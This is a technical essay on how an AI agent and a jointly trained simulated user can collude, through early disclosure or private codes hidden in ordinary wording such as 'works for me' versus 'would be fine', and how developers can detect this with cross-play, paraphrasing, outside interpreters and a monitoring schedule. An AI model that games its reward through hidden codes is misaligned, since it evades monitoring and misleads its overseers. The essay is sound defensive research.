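The penalty needs a model of what people would do, which researchers usually get by training a network to imitate recorded behaviour. Call this model's policy τ, so that τ(a) is the probability that a person takes action a in the current situation. Let π be the simulated user's policy and Q(a) the average reward that follows action a. Training then maximizes

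Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from τ and is zero when the two are equal. The number λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the best policy the derivative with respect to every π(a) equals the same constant:

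Q(a) − λ · log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The best policy starts from human frequencies and raises those of the actions that pay more.

Suppose 20% of real customers recite their whole instruction in their first message, and that doing so earns 0.2 more reward than waiting for questions. At a penalty strength of λ = 0.1, early disclosure has a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48, compared with 0.8 for waiting, so the trained customer discloses everything in the first message 1.48 / 2.28 = 65% of the time. At λ = 1, it does so 23% of the time, and with no penalty it would do so 100% of the time.

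The penalty therefore limits collusion without removing the incentive for it. A high λ keeps the simulated customer close to real customers, but it also blocks the changes she was being trained to make. The formula does not distinguish a useful adaptation that raises the reward by 0.2 from a harmful one that raises it by the same amount.

It works much better against behaviour that people almost never show. Suppose a real customer would write "Thu 3 100" once in a million conversations. At λ = 0.1, the trained customer would use this message half the time only if it earned about 1.4 more reward than the alternatives. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no message can earn that much more than another.

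The human model also has to stay the same throughout training. Suppose a developer trains at the cautious λ = 1, uses the result as the new τ, and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of early disclosure by e^0.2, so after ten rounds the customer discloses everything 65% of the time, the same rate as after one round at λ = 0.1. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) keeps the same imitation of human players as its anchor in every round to stop the final policy from drifting from human conventions.

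### Stronger players who still play like people

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this penalty in a planning method called piKL. They found that departing moderately from an imitation model can make play more human. In chess, a network trained to imitate players of a certain rating predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search with a closely related penalty for straying from the network raised this to 54.3%. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted people's moves better. This is probably because people plan ahead, which pure imitation captures poorly. Airline customers also pursue goals, so a small reward for getting the right flight might make an imitated customer more realistic, though these experiments did not test that.

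The largest test with people used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need each other's support to gain it. In the version studied, players can't send messages and have to signal through their moves. An earlier agent trained by self-play from scratch did very well among copies of itself but poorly among human-like players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that starting self-play from an imitation of people helped, but the policies still moved away from human play. Training therefore also needs something that keeps the policy close to human play after it starts there.

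Their agent, Diplodocus, kept the penalty during training but drew λ from a range of values, to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. It also assumed higher values of λ for the other players than it used for its own moves. This let it look for the best response to human-like players without playing exactly like one. The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the best average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

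The same asymmetry would suit an agent and its simulated user. The simulated user needs a high λ because it stands in for real people, while the agent can have a low one because it is meant to outperform the human staff in the recordings.

We can learn little about language from Diplomacy played without messages, and the evidence on language is weaker. In Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game, reward training made a speaker less successful with human listeners. Penalising the speaker for changing its wording recovered less than half of that loss.

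### Returning to human examples

A developer can also keep training on the human examples themselves, as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiators. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined self-play with observed examples of a group's existing behaviour. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that such examples enlarge the "basin of attraction" of the group's convention, meaning that self-play reaches it from more starting points.

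Jacob and colleagues' two-button game can illustrate this, with u and e again measuring how reliably the instructor and the executor keep to the ordinary meanings. Suppose human examples add a constant push w towards those meanings:

change in u = e − ½ + w

change in e = u − ½ + w

Adding the two lines shows that u + e grows whenever it starts above 1 − 2w. With w = 0.1, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.8, so the pair that started at u = 0.2 and e = 0.7 now keeps the ordinary meanings. A few examples can determine which convention the pair adopts when several would work equally well. Using them to prevent early disclosure is harder because the reward continues to favour it.

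### Teachers and students

Seeded iterated learning takes its idea from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested it on the French–English–German translation game described earlier. The cycle works as follows:

1. Train both models on human translations. These are the first students.
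2. Copy them to make teachers, and train the teachers together for a short time on the reward for correct German.
3. Have the French–English teacher translate many French sentences.
4. Train the French–English student to imitate those translations, but stop early.
5. Freeze that student for the moment, and train the English–German student to work with its English.
6. Copy the students to make the next teachers, and repeat.

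The student never receives the reward directly and learns only from a limited amount of imitation, which favours regular patterns over the teacher's oddities. In most cycles, a separate language model did score the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. When students in a simpler game instead copied the teacher's full word probabilities, longer imitation made their language worse. This fits the explanation, since copying everything the teacher does includes copying its drift.

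The table shows changes in BLEU. Before joint training, the English scored 29.4 and the German 15.7.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| French–English model frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both models, reward only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Both models, seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Lu and colleagues also compared the teacher–student cycle with a simpler method that adds an imitation loss on human text to every reward update. With a small weight on imitation, German improved by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. Weights 10 and 50 times larger stopped the drift, but German scored 0.9 and 3.6 points lower than with the cycle. The cycle avoided most of this trade-off, but when the researchers stopped it partway and continued with the reward alone, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving.

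Seeded iterated learning uses human data only in its first step. After that, each student imitates a teacher whose only link to human data is through the earlier cycles. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that this has a drawback. The finished model assigned a lower probability to real human translations than a model trained with a simpler method, which combines the task reward with imitation of human examples. But the simpler method's English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 training steps, and giving imitation more weight only delayed this. At the point of collapse, the reward and the human examples began to push the model in opposite directions. The researchers suspect this happened because the human examples were transcribed talks, while the task used photo captions.

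Their supervised variant adds the human examples to the teacher's training and leaves the student's training unchanged. It avoided the collapse, ended with the highest English score and produced German about as good as that of the other methods. It also came closer to human translations than the original cycle did, although the simpler method did best on that measure. An airline that tried this would want recordings of customers changing flights, because general chat could conflict with the task, as the talks did with the captions.

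These were small networks exchanging a single message. In a conversation, both sides write, so both would need the cycle. Lu and colleagues left dialogue to future work.

### Train the user on people, then freeze it

The third approach gives up joint training, so the simulated user can't develop a code with the agent. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues tested how much the human data contributes by training several assistants that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. All the assistants started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and were trained with the same judges and learning algorithm.

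All four simulated users were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first only had instructions to play a user. The second started each conversation with a real person's first message, and the third added personas such as an impatient user. The researchers trained the fourth on the user's side of about 269,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models.

In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there.

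| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the human-data user, against the initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the human-data user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

The assistant in the last row had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 with its own role-playing user, but people could hardly tell it from the model it started as. This is the clearest demonstration with real users that a large gain in simulation can bring no benefit, and it happened with a frozen simulator.

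Automatic tests show the same pattern across all four simulators. The middle columns of the next table give the judges' scores with the role-playing simulated user and with a held-out simulator trained on human conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The last column gives results from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and other models compare that reply with the initial assistant's.

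| Simulated user in training | With role-playing user | With held-out human-data user | WildBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% |
| Trained on human conversations | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% |

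The assistant in the bottom row did as well with the role-playing user as the assistant trained with that user. Better prompts closed part of the gap, but using a more capable model for the role-playing user brought no clear gain. Making the human-data user larger did help, and the WildBench win rate rose to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter version. Greater capability apparently helps a simulator that learns from human behaviour, but otherwise makes it more fluent without making it more like a person.

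The study is limited as evidence for an airline. The advantage was largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics and programming, where success depends mostly on finding a correct answer. Changing a flight also has a correct answer, though the agent has to find it out from the customer. The 58% win rate is a moderate improvement on a small model, and people tested only the role-playing and human-data versions.

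MIMESIS, from October 2026, extends the approach to agents that complete tasks. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations, then on a dataset in which users had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. They then applied reinforcement learning, based partly on 13 habits found in that dataset, such as hiding a requirement or refusing to clarify. This made the simulated user's difficulty more realistic. On τ-bench, an agent's success rates with purpose-built simulators were within 10.3 points of its rate with real users, closer than with any off-the-shelf model.

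Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with the frozen simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulated users, all language models that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1. Coaching notes drawn from the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. The researchers did not test the trained agents with people. The two training users also differed in more than their human data, so the result supports the method as a whole rather than any single part of it.

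In May 2026, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, gave a mathematical reason for wanting an accurate simulator. Let δᵢ be the difference between the simulator's and a real user's probabilities for the next message at turn i, and let R_max be the largest reward per turn. Over H turns, an agent's real and simulated scores differ by at most

R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ, with i running from 0 to H − 1

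An early error adds more to the bound because it affects every later turn. If the error is the same size δ at each turn, the bound is 28δ · R_max for seven turns and 105δ · R_max for fourteen, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the bound. This quadratic growth depends on the agent earning reward at every turn. When the reward comes only at the end, as in a flight booking and in the paper's experiments, the same argument gives a bound proportional to the number of turns.

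In those experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary prompted user reached 89.3% on maths tutoring conversations, and one trained with a "calibrated" user reached 91.5%. On document editing, training with the prompted user lowered the model's BLEU score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with the calibrated user raised it to 34.6. But the calibrated user had learned to imitate a large language model, Qwen3-235B, rather than people, and the same model played the user in the tests. The results therefore show that it helps to train with a user who resembles the test user, but not that human data provides such a user.

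All three projects froze the simulated user while the agent trained, so they don't show how well human data would keep a simulator close to real behaviour if it continued to learn from reward.

### Ordinary words with a private meaning

A simulated user can stay close to human wording and still use it to mean something people don't. In the earlier example, a trained customer writes "Thursday works for me" if she has a deadline and "Thursday would be fine" if she doesn't. If real customers use both sentences equally often whether or not they have a deadline, the penalty for this code is λ · log 2, or about 0.07 at λ = 0.1. If the code saves the agent two questions, each of which would lower the reward by 0.05, the pair gains 0.10, which is more than the penalty. At λ = 1 the penalty is 0.69, which is more than the pair gains from the full code.

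The penalty for departing from human data depends on how much hidden information the choice of sentence carries, even when the sentences look normal. If half of all customers have deadlines, each sentence appears exactly as often as it does in human conversations, so a developer who compared only overall word frequencies would see no change.

Imitation may not remove such a code either. A consistent code is easy for a student to learn, so the teacher–student cycle could pass it on. In the translation game, the cycle made the English about 11% more natural as scored by the language model, but meaning did not improve when measured with a program that matched captions to pictures. Human examples would counter the code only if each one included the customer's actual goal, so that the simulator could learn that people with and without deadlines talk alike.

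### Reactions to yesterday's agent

As training changes the agent, it says things that nobody in the logs had to answer, and the simulator has to extrapolate. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator's replies can then become unrealistic and that the agent can learn to exploit them. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, describe the same problem in Overcooked, where reward training leads an agent into situations that the recorded human pairs never reached. They made their imitation model of human players more robust by starting it from a competent self-play agent and then training it on human games, assuming that people act more like experts than like random players. In tests with simulated humans, agents trained with this model did best, and agents trained with an ordinary imitation model did worse than self-play agents.

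The assistant trained on the older ChatGPT logs kept its lead with the held-out user from a different period, so some change in agents and users is evidently tolerable, at least in open-ended chat.

A more specific error arises when developers label the logs. They often want a simulator they can steer, for example by asking for a frustrated customer. A common way to build one is to have a model read each finished conversation and write a label such as "ends up frustrated", then train the simulator to produce the customer's messages from that label. In May 2026, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues showed in *Controllable User Simulation* that this makes the simulator's behaviour depend on the agent in the logs. The original customer may have become frustrated because that agent was unhelpful, but the simulated customer becomes frustrated even with a better agent, because the simulator was trained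 to follow the label.

Their numerical example is a shop with two products. Customers buy the first product 80% of the time when the agent recommends it, and the second 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half the conversations in the logs are labelled "buys". A new agent that always recommends the first product would sell to 80% of real customers. But the simulator still labels half its customers "buys", and these labels determine whether they buy, whatever the agent recommends, so the measured success rate stays at 50%. In training, such a simulator would give the agent no reason to prefer the better recommendation.

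An evaluator could try to correct for this by giving more weight to simulated conversations that real customers would be more likely to have with the new agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this becomes impractical as conversations get longer. Let η be the smallest variance that the mismatch between the old and new agents adds to the weights in a single turn. After T turns, the variance of the weights is at least

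(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, this is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. By a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted five-turn conversations are worth about 620 ordinary ones, and 1,000 weighted twenty-turn conversations are worth only about 150. The problem comes from the labels, so it would remain even if every simulated message were perfectly written.

The proof covers only labels that the agent's behaviour can influence. The customer's deadline, spending limit and traits such as low patience are safe because they are fixed before the conversation starts. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using such traits, or a mood that the simulator updates at each turn based on the conversation so far, so that good service can calm a customer down. A third option is to tell the simulator which agent it is facing. In tests on two sets of conversations, these simulators kept more of the natural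 variety and coped better with unfamiliar agents than simulators with after-the-fact labels.

Suh and colleagues' simulated user, which was trained on human data, may have a mild form of the problem, because a model wrote each user's goal after reading the whole conversation. The effect was probably small, since people usually have a broad goal, such as rewriting a text, before they start, and the assistant trained with this simulated user did improve with real people.

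They suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, which gives errors less time to build up. But an agent that sees only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a question now prevents a wrong booking later. They also propose letting people talk to the improved agent from time to time and retraining the simulator on those conversations. The simulated user would then change along with the agent, as in joint training, but it would learn from people's reactions instead of a reward. This would bring back some of the cost of human data that simulation was supposed to avoid.

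## How can co-adaptation be detected without people?

The training reward can't show whether an agent and its simulated user share a private code, because a code that both follow gets the same reward as plain English. Denamganaï (2026) proves a similar result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. In that setup, a writer model describes another model's internal state in English, and a reader trained with the writer reconstructs the state from the description. No reconstruction score can show whether the writer and reader use words in their ordinary meanings. To detect such a code, a developer has to change the partner or the messages and check whether performance drops.

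### Splitting a gain into three parts

Liu and colleagues' published results show how this works. They trained small GPT-2 models on MultiWOZ dialogues in two stages. First they trained the simulated user for 100 cycles of 128 dialogues while the agent stayed fixed. Then they fixed the trained user and trained the agent for another 100 cycles. For comparison, they trained an agent with the original user, which had only learned to imitate recorded dialogues. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test goals.

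| Agent | With the original user | With the trained user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 86.9% | 3.9 |
| Trained with the original user | 86.5% | 90.1% | 3.6 |
| Trained with the trained user | 84.1% | 92.9% | 8.8 |

Between the original pair and the jointly trained pair, success rises by 9.9 points. Replacing only the agent accounts for 1.1 points, and replacing only the user for 3.9. The remaining 4.9 points appear only when the trained agent and the trained user are together. If S is the success rate, A the agent and U the user, with 0 for the original version and 1 for the jointly trained one, this excess is

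[ S(A₁, U₁) − S(A₁, U₀) ] − [ S(A₀, U₁) − S(A₀, U₀) ] = 8.8 − 3.9 = 4.9

The middle row helps to interpret the 3.9 points. The trained user might have learned the habits of the original agent, which it had practised with, but it also raised success by 3.6 points with an agent it had never met, so it had become easier to serve in general. It may now state its needs more clearly, which is harmless but doesn't give agents useful practice. The change could also be collusion, since a simulated customer that recites its whole instruction is easier for every agent to serve. The excess leaves out general changes like these, so a developer has to watch the gain with unfamiliar agents as well.

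Some excess is likely, but its size is also uncertain. A success rate p measured on 1,000 dialogues has a variance of p(1 − p)/1,000. If the four results are independent, the square root of their summed variances gives the excess a standard error of 2.1 points, and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 9.1 points.

Because every pairing faced the same goals, the results are not fully independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. Here, that would mean calculating the excess for each goal and then the standard error of those 1,000 values. This error is usually smaller than one that treats the results as independent, because a hard goal tends to be hard for every pair. Liu and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation. Neither method accounts for chance variation between training runs.

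Liu and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, arguing that the agent learned better because it practised with a better user. They point to the 90.1% success of a pair that had never trained together. To check whether the agent had moved away from natural language, they also had it reply to recorded human messages. Its BLEU score against the original human replies rose from 18.1 to 19.1. Its success on these recordings rose from 71.5% to 74.0% (p = 0.03), so it had learned something that did not depend on its partner.

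The BLEU check measures only the agent's wording in replies to people, so it would miss a code in the trained user's messages. A single swapped word, like "punk" for "child" in the translation game, would also barely change the score. Liu and colleagues alternated reward updates with imitation of human dialogues, which probably helped keep the agent's wording from drifting.

With the original user, the jointly trained agent did only 1.1 points better than the untrained one, which is within the margin of error, and 2.4 points worse than the agent that had practised with that user. The pair may have developed a private code, or the agent may be used to complete, orderly requests and struggle with vaguer ones. The excess shows how much the agent depends on its partner, but finding the cause requires other tests.

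### Which test finds which problem?

The table applies six such tests to four changes in the simulated airline customer. The answers follow from how each test works and have not been checked in an experiment. The first three tests require both pairing the trained agent with a new user and pairing the trained user with a new agent.

| Test | She writes "Thu 3 100" | "Window seat" means a deadline | "Works for me" means a deadline, "would be fine" means none | She recites her whole instruction |
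|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint as partner | yes | yes | yes | if the agent has stopped asking |
| Partner from another training run | usually | usually | usually | no |
| Partner from another model family | usually | yes | yes | if the new user withholds facts |
| Paraphrased messages | sometimes | no | yes | no |
| Third model interprets the dialogue | sometimes | yes | yes | no |
| Likelihood as human text | yes | no | no | rarely |

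Early disclosure, in the last column, is the hardest to catch because it involves no code. A developer can look for it directly by recording when the customer reveals each fact and whether the agent had asked for it.

### Changing the partner

The easiest unfamiliar partners to obtain are earlier checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. The original agent and user in Liu and colleagues' table are checkpoints from just before reward training. With several checkpoints of each side, a developer can fill in a larger table and look for agents that do best with the user from their own stage of training. This test misses any code the agent and user developed before the earliest checkpoint. An early user may also just be less competent, so the calculation subtracts its effect on other agents.

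Partners from other training runs are more independent, and their codes can be incompatible. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) paired small agents that had learned to exchange symbols in separate runs. Across 90 pairings, messages improved performance by an average of only 0.001. In 51 of the pairings, messages made performance worse because the receiver linked the symbol to the wrong state.

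A good score with such a partner is harder to interpret, because two runs can arrive at the same code. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, studied the effect of partner similarity in the card game Hanabi by testing all 900 combinations of 30 trained models. For each combination, they calculated how often the new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner in the same situation. This similarity correlated strongly with the cross-play score (0.87 to 0.91). A small cross-play gap may therefore mean that the agent is flexible, or only that the test partner resembled the training partner.

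A developer can check this by replaying saved conversations and having both simulated users generate the next message. Exact wording will rarely match, so the developer has to compare actions, such as "reveals the deadline" or "accepts the offer". If the two users nearly always choose the same action, the test adds little.

Separate runs usually share code and settings and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their random choices. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this inflates cross-play scores. They used Other-Play, which shuffles interchangeable labels during training, in a cooperative game called Yokai. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded eleven implementations that scored too low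 in self-play.

Among the other eleven, partners from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and those from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). So varying the seed was enough in this case. The study covers one game and one training method, and that method, unlike ordinary joint training, was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions.

Language models call for further caution because separate runs of an airline agent would normally start from the same pretrained model, whereas the Yokai agents started from random weights. In experiments by Carmeli and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4o that had invented their languages separately understood each other far better than GPT-4o and another company's model did. Changing only the seed would not remove such shared habits.

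Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tended to form clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, so testing only a few seeds can miss a whole cluster and give misleading results. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weak agents. If every agent plays every other, each weak agent affects many scores, so those scores are not independent. The researchers therefore used each seed in only one pairing per implementation when they calculated confidence intervals.

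### A simulator from another family

A simulated user built on a different company's model has less in common with the agent. Its replies must stay out of training, and its scores must not influence which version of the agent the developer keeps, a rule that Cai and colleagues followed.

Results from Suh and colleagues illustrate both the value and the limits of this test. Real people did not prefer the assistant trained with a role-playing user to the untrained assistant, but the trained assistant scored about 12 points higher with the held-out simulator. A developer who saw only this gain would have concluded that training had worked.

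The held-out simulator was more useful for comparing assistants, since people preferred the assistant that scored highest with it. Suh and colleagues point out that comparisons are fair only when the assistants are tested with the same simulator, because some simulators are easier than others.

The same judge models scored the assistants in training and in this test, so part of the 12-point gain may come from learning what those judges score highly. On WildBench, with different judges, the role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one only narrowly. A test with a held-out simulator therefore also needs a held-out judge, unless a program can check the result.

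A test of one or two turns could also miss most of the difference between an assistant trained with the human-data user and one trained with a role-playing user. In tests with the human-data user, the gap between the two assistants grew in longer conversations, while in tests with the role-playing user it stayed about the same.

Using several model families lowers the chance that they all miss the same problem, but someone still has to read a sample of the conversations. For example, Phan and colleagues tried an unseen user model that refused to play its role in a persuasion task, so the agent received scores of zero that didn't reflect its performance.

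### Changing or reinterpreting the messages

A developer can also keep the pair together and have an outside model paraphrase each message before it arrives. If "Thursday works for me" and "Thursday would be fine" both arrive as "Thursday is okay", the agent loses the hidden signal in the wording and makes more mistakes. Paraphrasing would miss the "window seat" code, because the agent could still recognise "a seat by the window" as meaning a deadline.

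Paraphrasing can also introduce errors or remove real difficulties. It might turn the ambiguous "by 3" into "landing by 3", which could be wrong or give the agent more help than any customer would. The developer should therefore paraphrase the original pair's messages too, and measure how much more the trained pair's performance drops.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that agents can learn to pass information through the number of turns they take, whatever they say. For example, a simulated customer could send two greetings if she has a deadline and one if she doesn't. To find such a code, a developer can check whether a simple program can predict whether she has the hidden deadline from the number and length of the messages alone.

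A third model can test whether the dialogue makes sense to an outsider by reading it and choosing the customer's real goal from a list. The list must include close alternatives, such as the same flight with a different deadline. If the agent books the right flight but the third model can't identify which flight the customer wanted, the agent may be using a code.

Denamganaï used a test like this and added a control for lucky guesses. Some wrong options are easy to rule out without any evidence, so the reader also has to choose after seeing text from an unrelated conversation. If it scores 70% with the right dialogue and 40% with an unrelated one, the dialogue has closed half of the distance between 40% and a perfect score:

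(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

The study tested writers trained from two language models, Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, an outside reader understood the descriptions at least as well as the reader trained with the writer, so there was no sign of a private code. Gemma's own reader did better than an outside one in some tests. But both writers' descriptions were too vague for a reader to reliably tell the true account of a conversation from close alternatives. A judge model reading the descriptions closed 12% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

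If a third model fails to understand a dialogue, the information may be missing rather than hidden in a code. The agent's own success helps to tell the two apart. An agent that keeps booking the right flight must be getting the information somewhere, but one that fails as often as the third model probably isn't.

The simplest text check measures how likely each message is according to a model trained on human writing. For a message of n words, the score is

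(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

This would flag "Thu 3 100" if customers rarely write that way. It wouldn't flag a fluent lie about a window seat, just as Lee and colleagues' language-model reward repaired grammar without restoring the right nouns. The developer should compare the full range of scores with the range for real customers, because text that is too predictable can also be a warning sign. Making this comparison separately for customers with and without a deadline helps, since a private code may not show in the overall frequencies.

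### Messages that nobody uses

A receiver can ignore an informative message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. Most of the measures it reviews cover only signalling.

Researchers trained pairs of small networks on games in which the rewards for each combination of actions changed every round. The players could exchange messages without penalty before acting. Each player's messages predicted its own next action, so the players seemed to be announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. In the smallest game, the original messages still predicted the sender's action about as well, scoring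 0.198 compared with 0.202 in the first training, although the other player never received them.

The connection was a side effect of using the same internal layers to produce the action and the message, so whatever distinguished one action from another also affected the message. When separate networks produced the two, the score fell to 0.028.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues kept the situation fixed, substituted each possible message and recorded how the receiver's action changed. In 89% to 99.9% of games, depending on their size, the message had almost no effect. The underlying quantity is the mutual information between message m and action a in one situation:

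I = Σ p(m) · p(a | m) · log₂( p(a | m) / p(a) )

The sum runs over all messages and actions. Suppose a customer is equally likely to send either of two messages, and the agent books the early flight 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. Then I is 0.53 bits. If the agent books the early flight equally often after both, I is zero, even if the messages reveal a lot about the customer.

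Deleting the messages can be a misleading test, because a network that has never seen a blank message may fail on the unfamiliar input even if the messages were useless.

In the airline conversation, a developer can stop a saved dialogue at one message and edit either its meaning or its wording. Changing "land by 3" to "land by 6" should change which flights the agent considers, while changing it to "be on the ground by 3" should not. If the first edit has no effect, the agent isn't using what the message says, and if the second has an effect, the agent depends on the wording. The developer has to run the rest of the conversation after each edit, because the effect may appear several turns later. There are too many possible messages to try them all, so the developer would test a sample.

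The same test works on the agent's questions and can show whether the simulated customer gives information before being asked. Suppose the developer replaces "When do you need to land?" with "Thank you for waiting", and the simulated customer states her deadline anyway. If this happens much more often than with real customers, the agent's questions no longer affect the outcome, even if it still asks them.

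### Varied wording that ignores the customer

Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, because a sudden fall can mean that the model has started to repeat itself. But entropy can stay high even if an agent ignores the customer. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of customer and four possible replies. One agent gives each kind of customer a different reply, and another picks a reply at random. Across all customers, both agents' replies have an entropy of two bits, but only the first agent's replies depend on the kind of customer.

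If X is the input and Z the output, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the output depends on the input. H(Z | X) measures the variety that remains for a single input. For the first agent, I(X; Z) is two bits and H(Z | X) is zero, and for the second agent these values are reversed. A developer who tracks only H(Z | X) would see a higher value for the second agent, which ignores its customers.

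In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and similar tasks, and found that the models' reasoning stayed varied but increasingly followed templates that would have fitted any problem. They call this template collapse. To detect it, they took the reasoning written for a batch of prompts and calculated how likely the model was to write each piece in response to each prompt in the batch. They then counted how often the original prompt was the best match. With 64 prompts, reasoning that didn't depend on its prompt would be matched correctly about 1.6% of the time.

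Retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. In one experiment on a box-pushing puzzle, the researchers trained some models on prompts whose rewards varied more and others on prompts whose rewards varied less.

| Variation in reward | Success | Dependence on the prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
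| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model in the last row had almost as much entropy as the one in the first row but about half its success rate, so measuring entropy didn't reveal the difference. Checking output format didn't help either, because models with nearly perfect formatting could still depend little on their prompts.

Retrieval accuracy is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of quality. Across training runs, the best version of the mutual-information measure correlated with success at only 0.39, and entropy did worse, at −0.11 to −0.14. In another comparison, one way of selecting training data raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. All the experiments trained a single model and applied the test to its reasoning rather than to messages to a partner.

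The test could ask the trained model to match each simulated customer's messages to her written instruction. A low score would mean that the simulator had stopped following its instructions, for instance because every customer now asks for the same easy booking. A high score can also be a bad sign, because a private code between the agent and the simulator would make the messages easier for the trained model to match. To check for this, the developer could run the same test with a frozen outside model. If the trained model improves and the outside model doesn't, the agent and the simulator have probably developed a code.

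### A monitoring routine

No experiment has established how often to run these tests or which results should stop training. The figures below are reasonable starting points for a project like the airline's.

| When | What to log | What should stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Reward, number of turns, share of agent turns with a question, and when the customer reveals each fact | The customer reveals facts earlier than real customers do, and the agent asks fewer questions |
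| Every 100 updates, with 200 goals | Success of each side with the other's original version, retrieval accuracy, and likelihood as human text | The reward rises while success with the original partner falls, or retrieval accuracy falls by half |
| Every 500 updates, with at least 1,000 goals | Full cross-play table, a simulator from another family, edited and paraphrased messages, and a third model's interpretation | The 95% interval for the excess lies entirely above 3 points, or the third model understands less while the pair's success holds steady |
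| Once, after training | Success with a second outside simulator and a judge not used before | The agent does no better than it did before joint training |

The last simulator has to stay unused until the end. If a developer repeatedly chooses the version that scores best with the first outside simulator, that simulator has become part of training, even though it never supplied a reward.

Checks that use few dialogues can detect only large problems. At success rates around 85%, an excess measured with 200 independent dialogues per pairing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The standard error falls to 2.3 points with 1,000 dialogues and 1.0 with 5,000. Using the same goals for every pairing usually reduces it further, as long as the developer calculates the error goal by goal.

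Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is 64%. Repeating a failed check with new goals, and stopping the run only if the second check also fails, reduces the chance of stopping by mistake to about 5%. Training should pause between the two checks, because otherwise the second would test a different agent.

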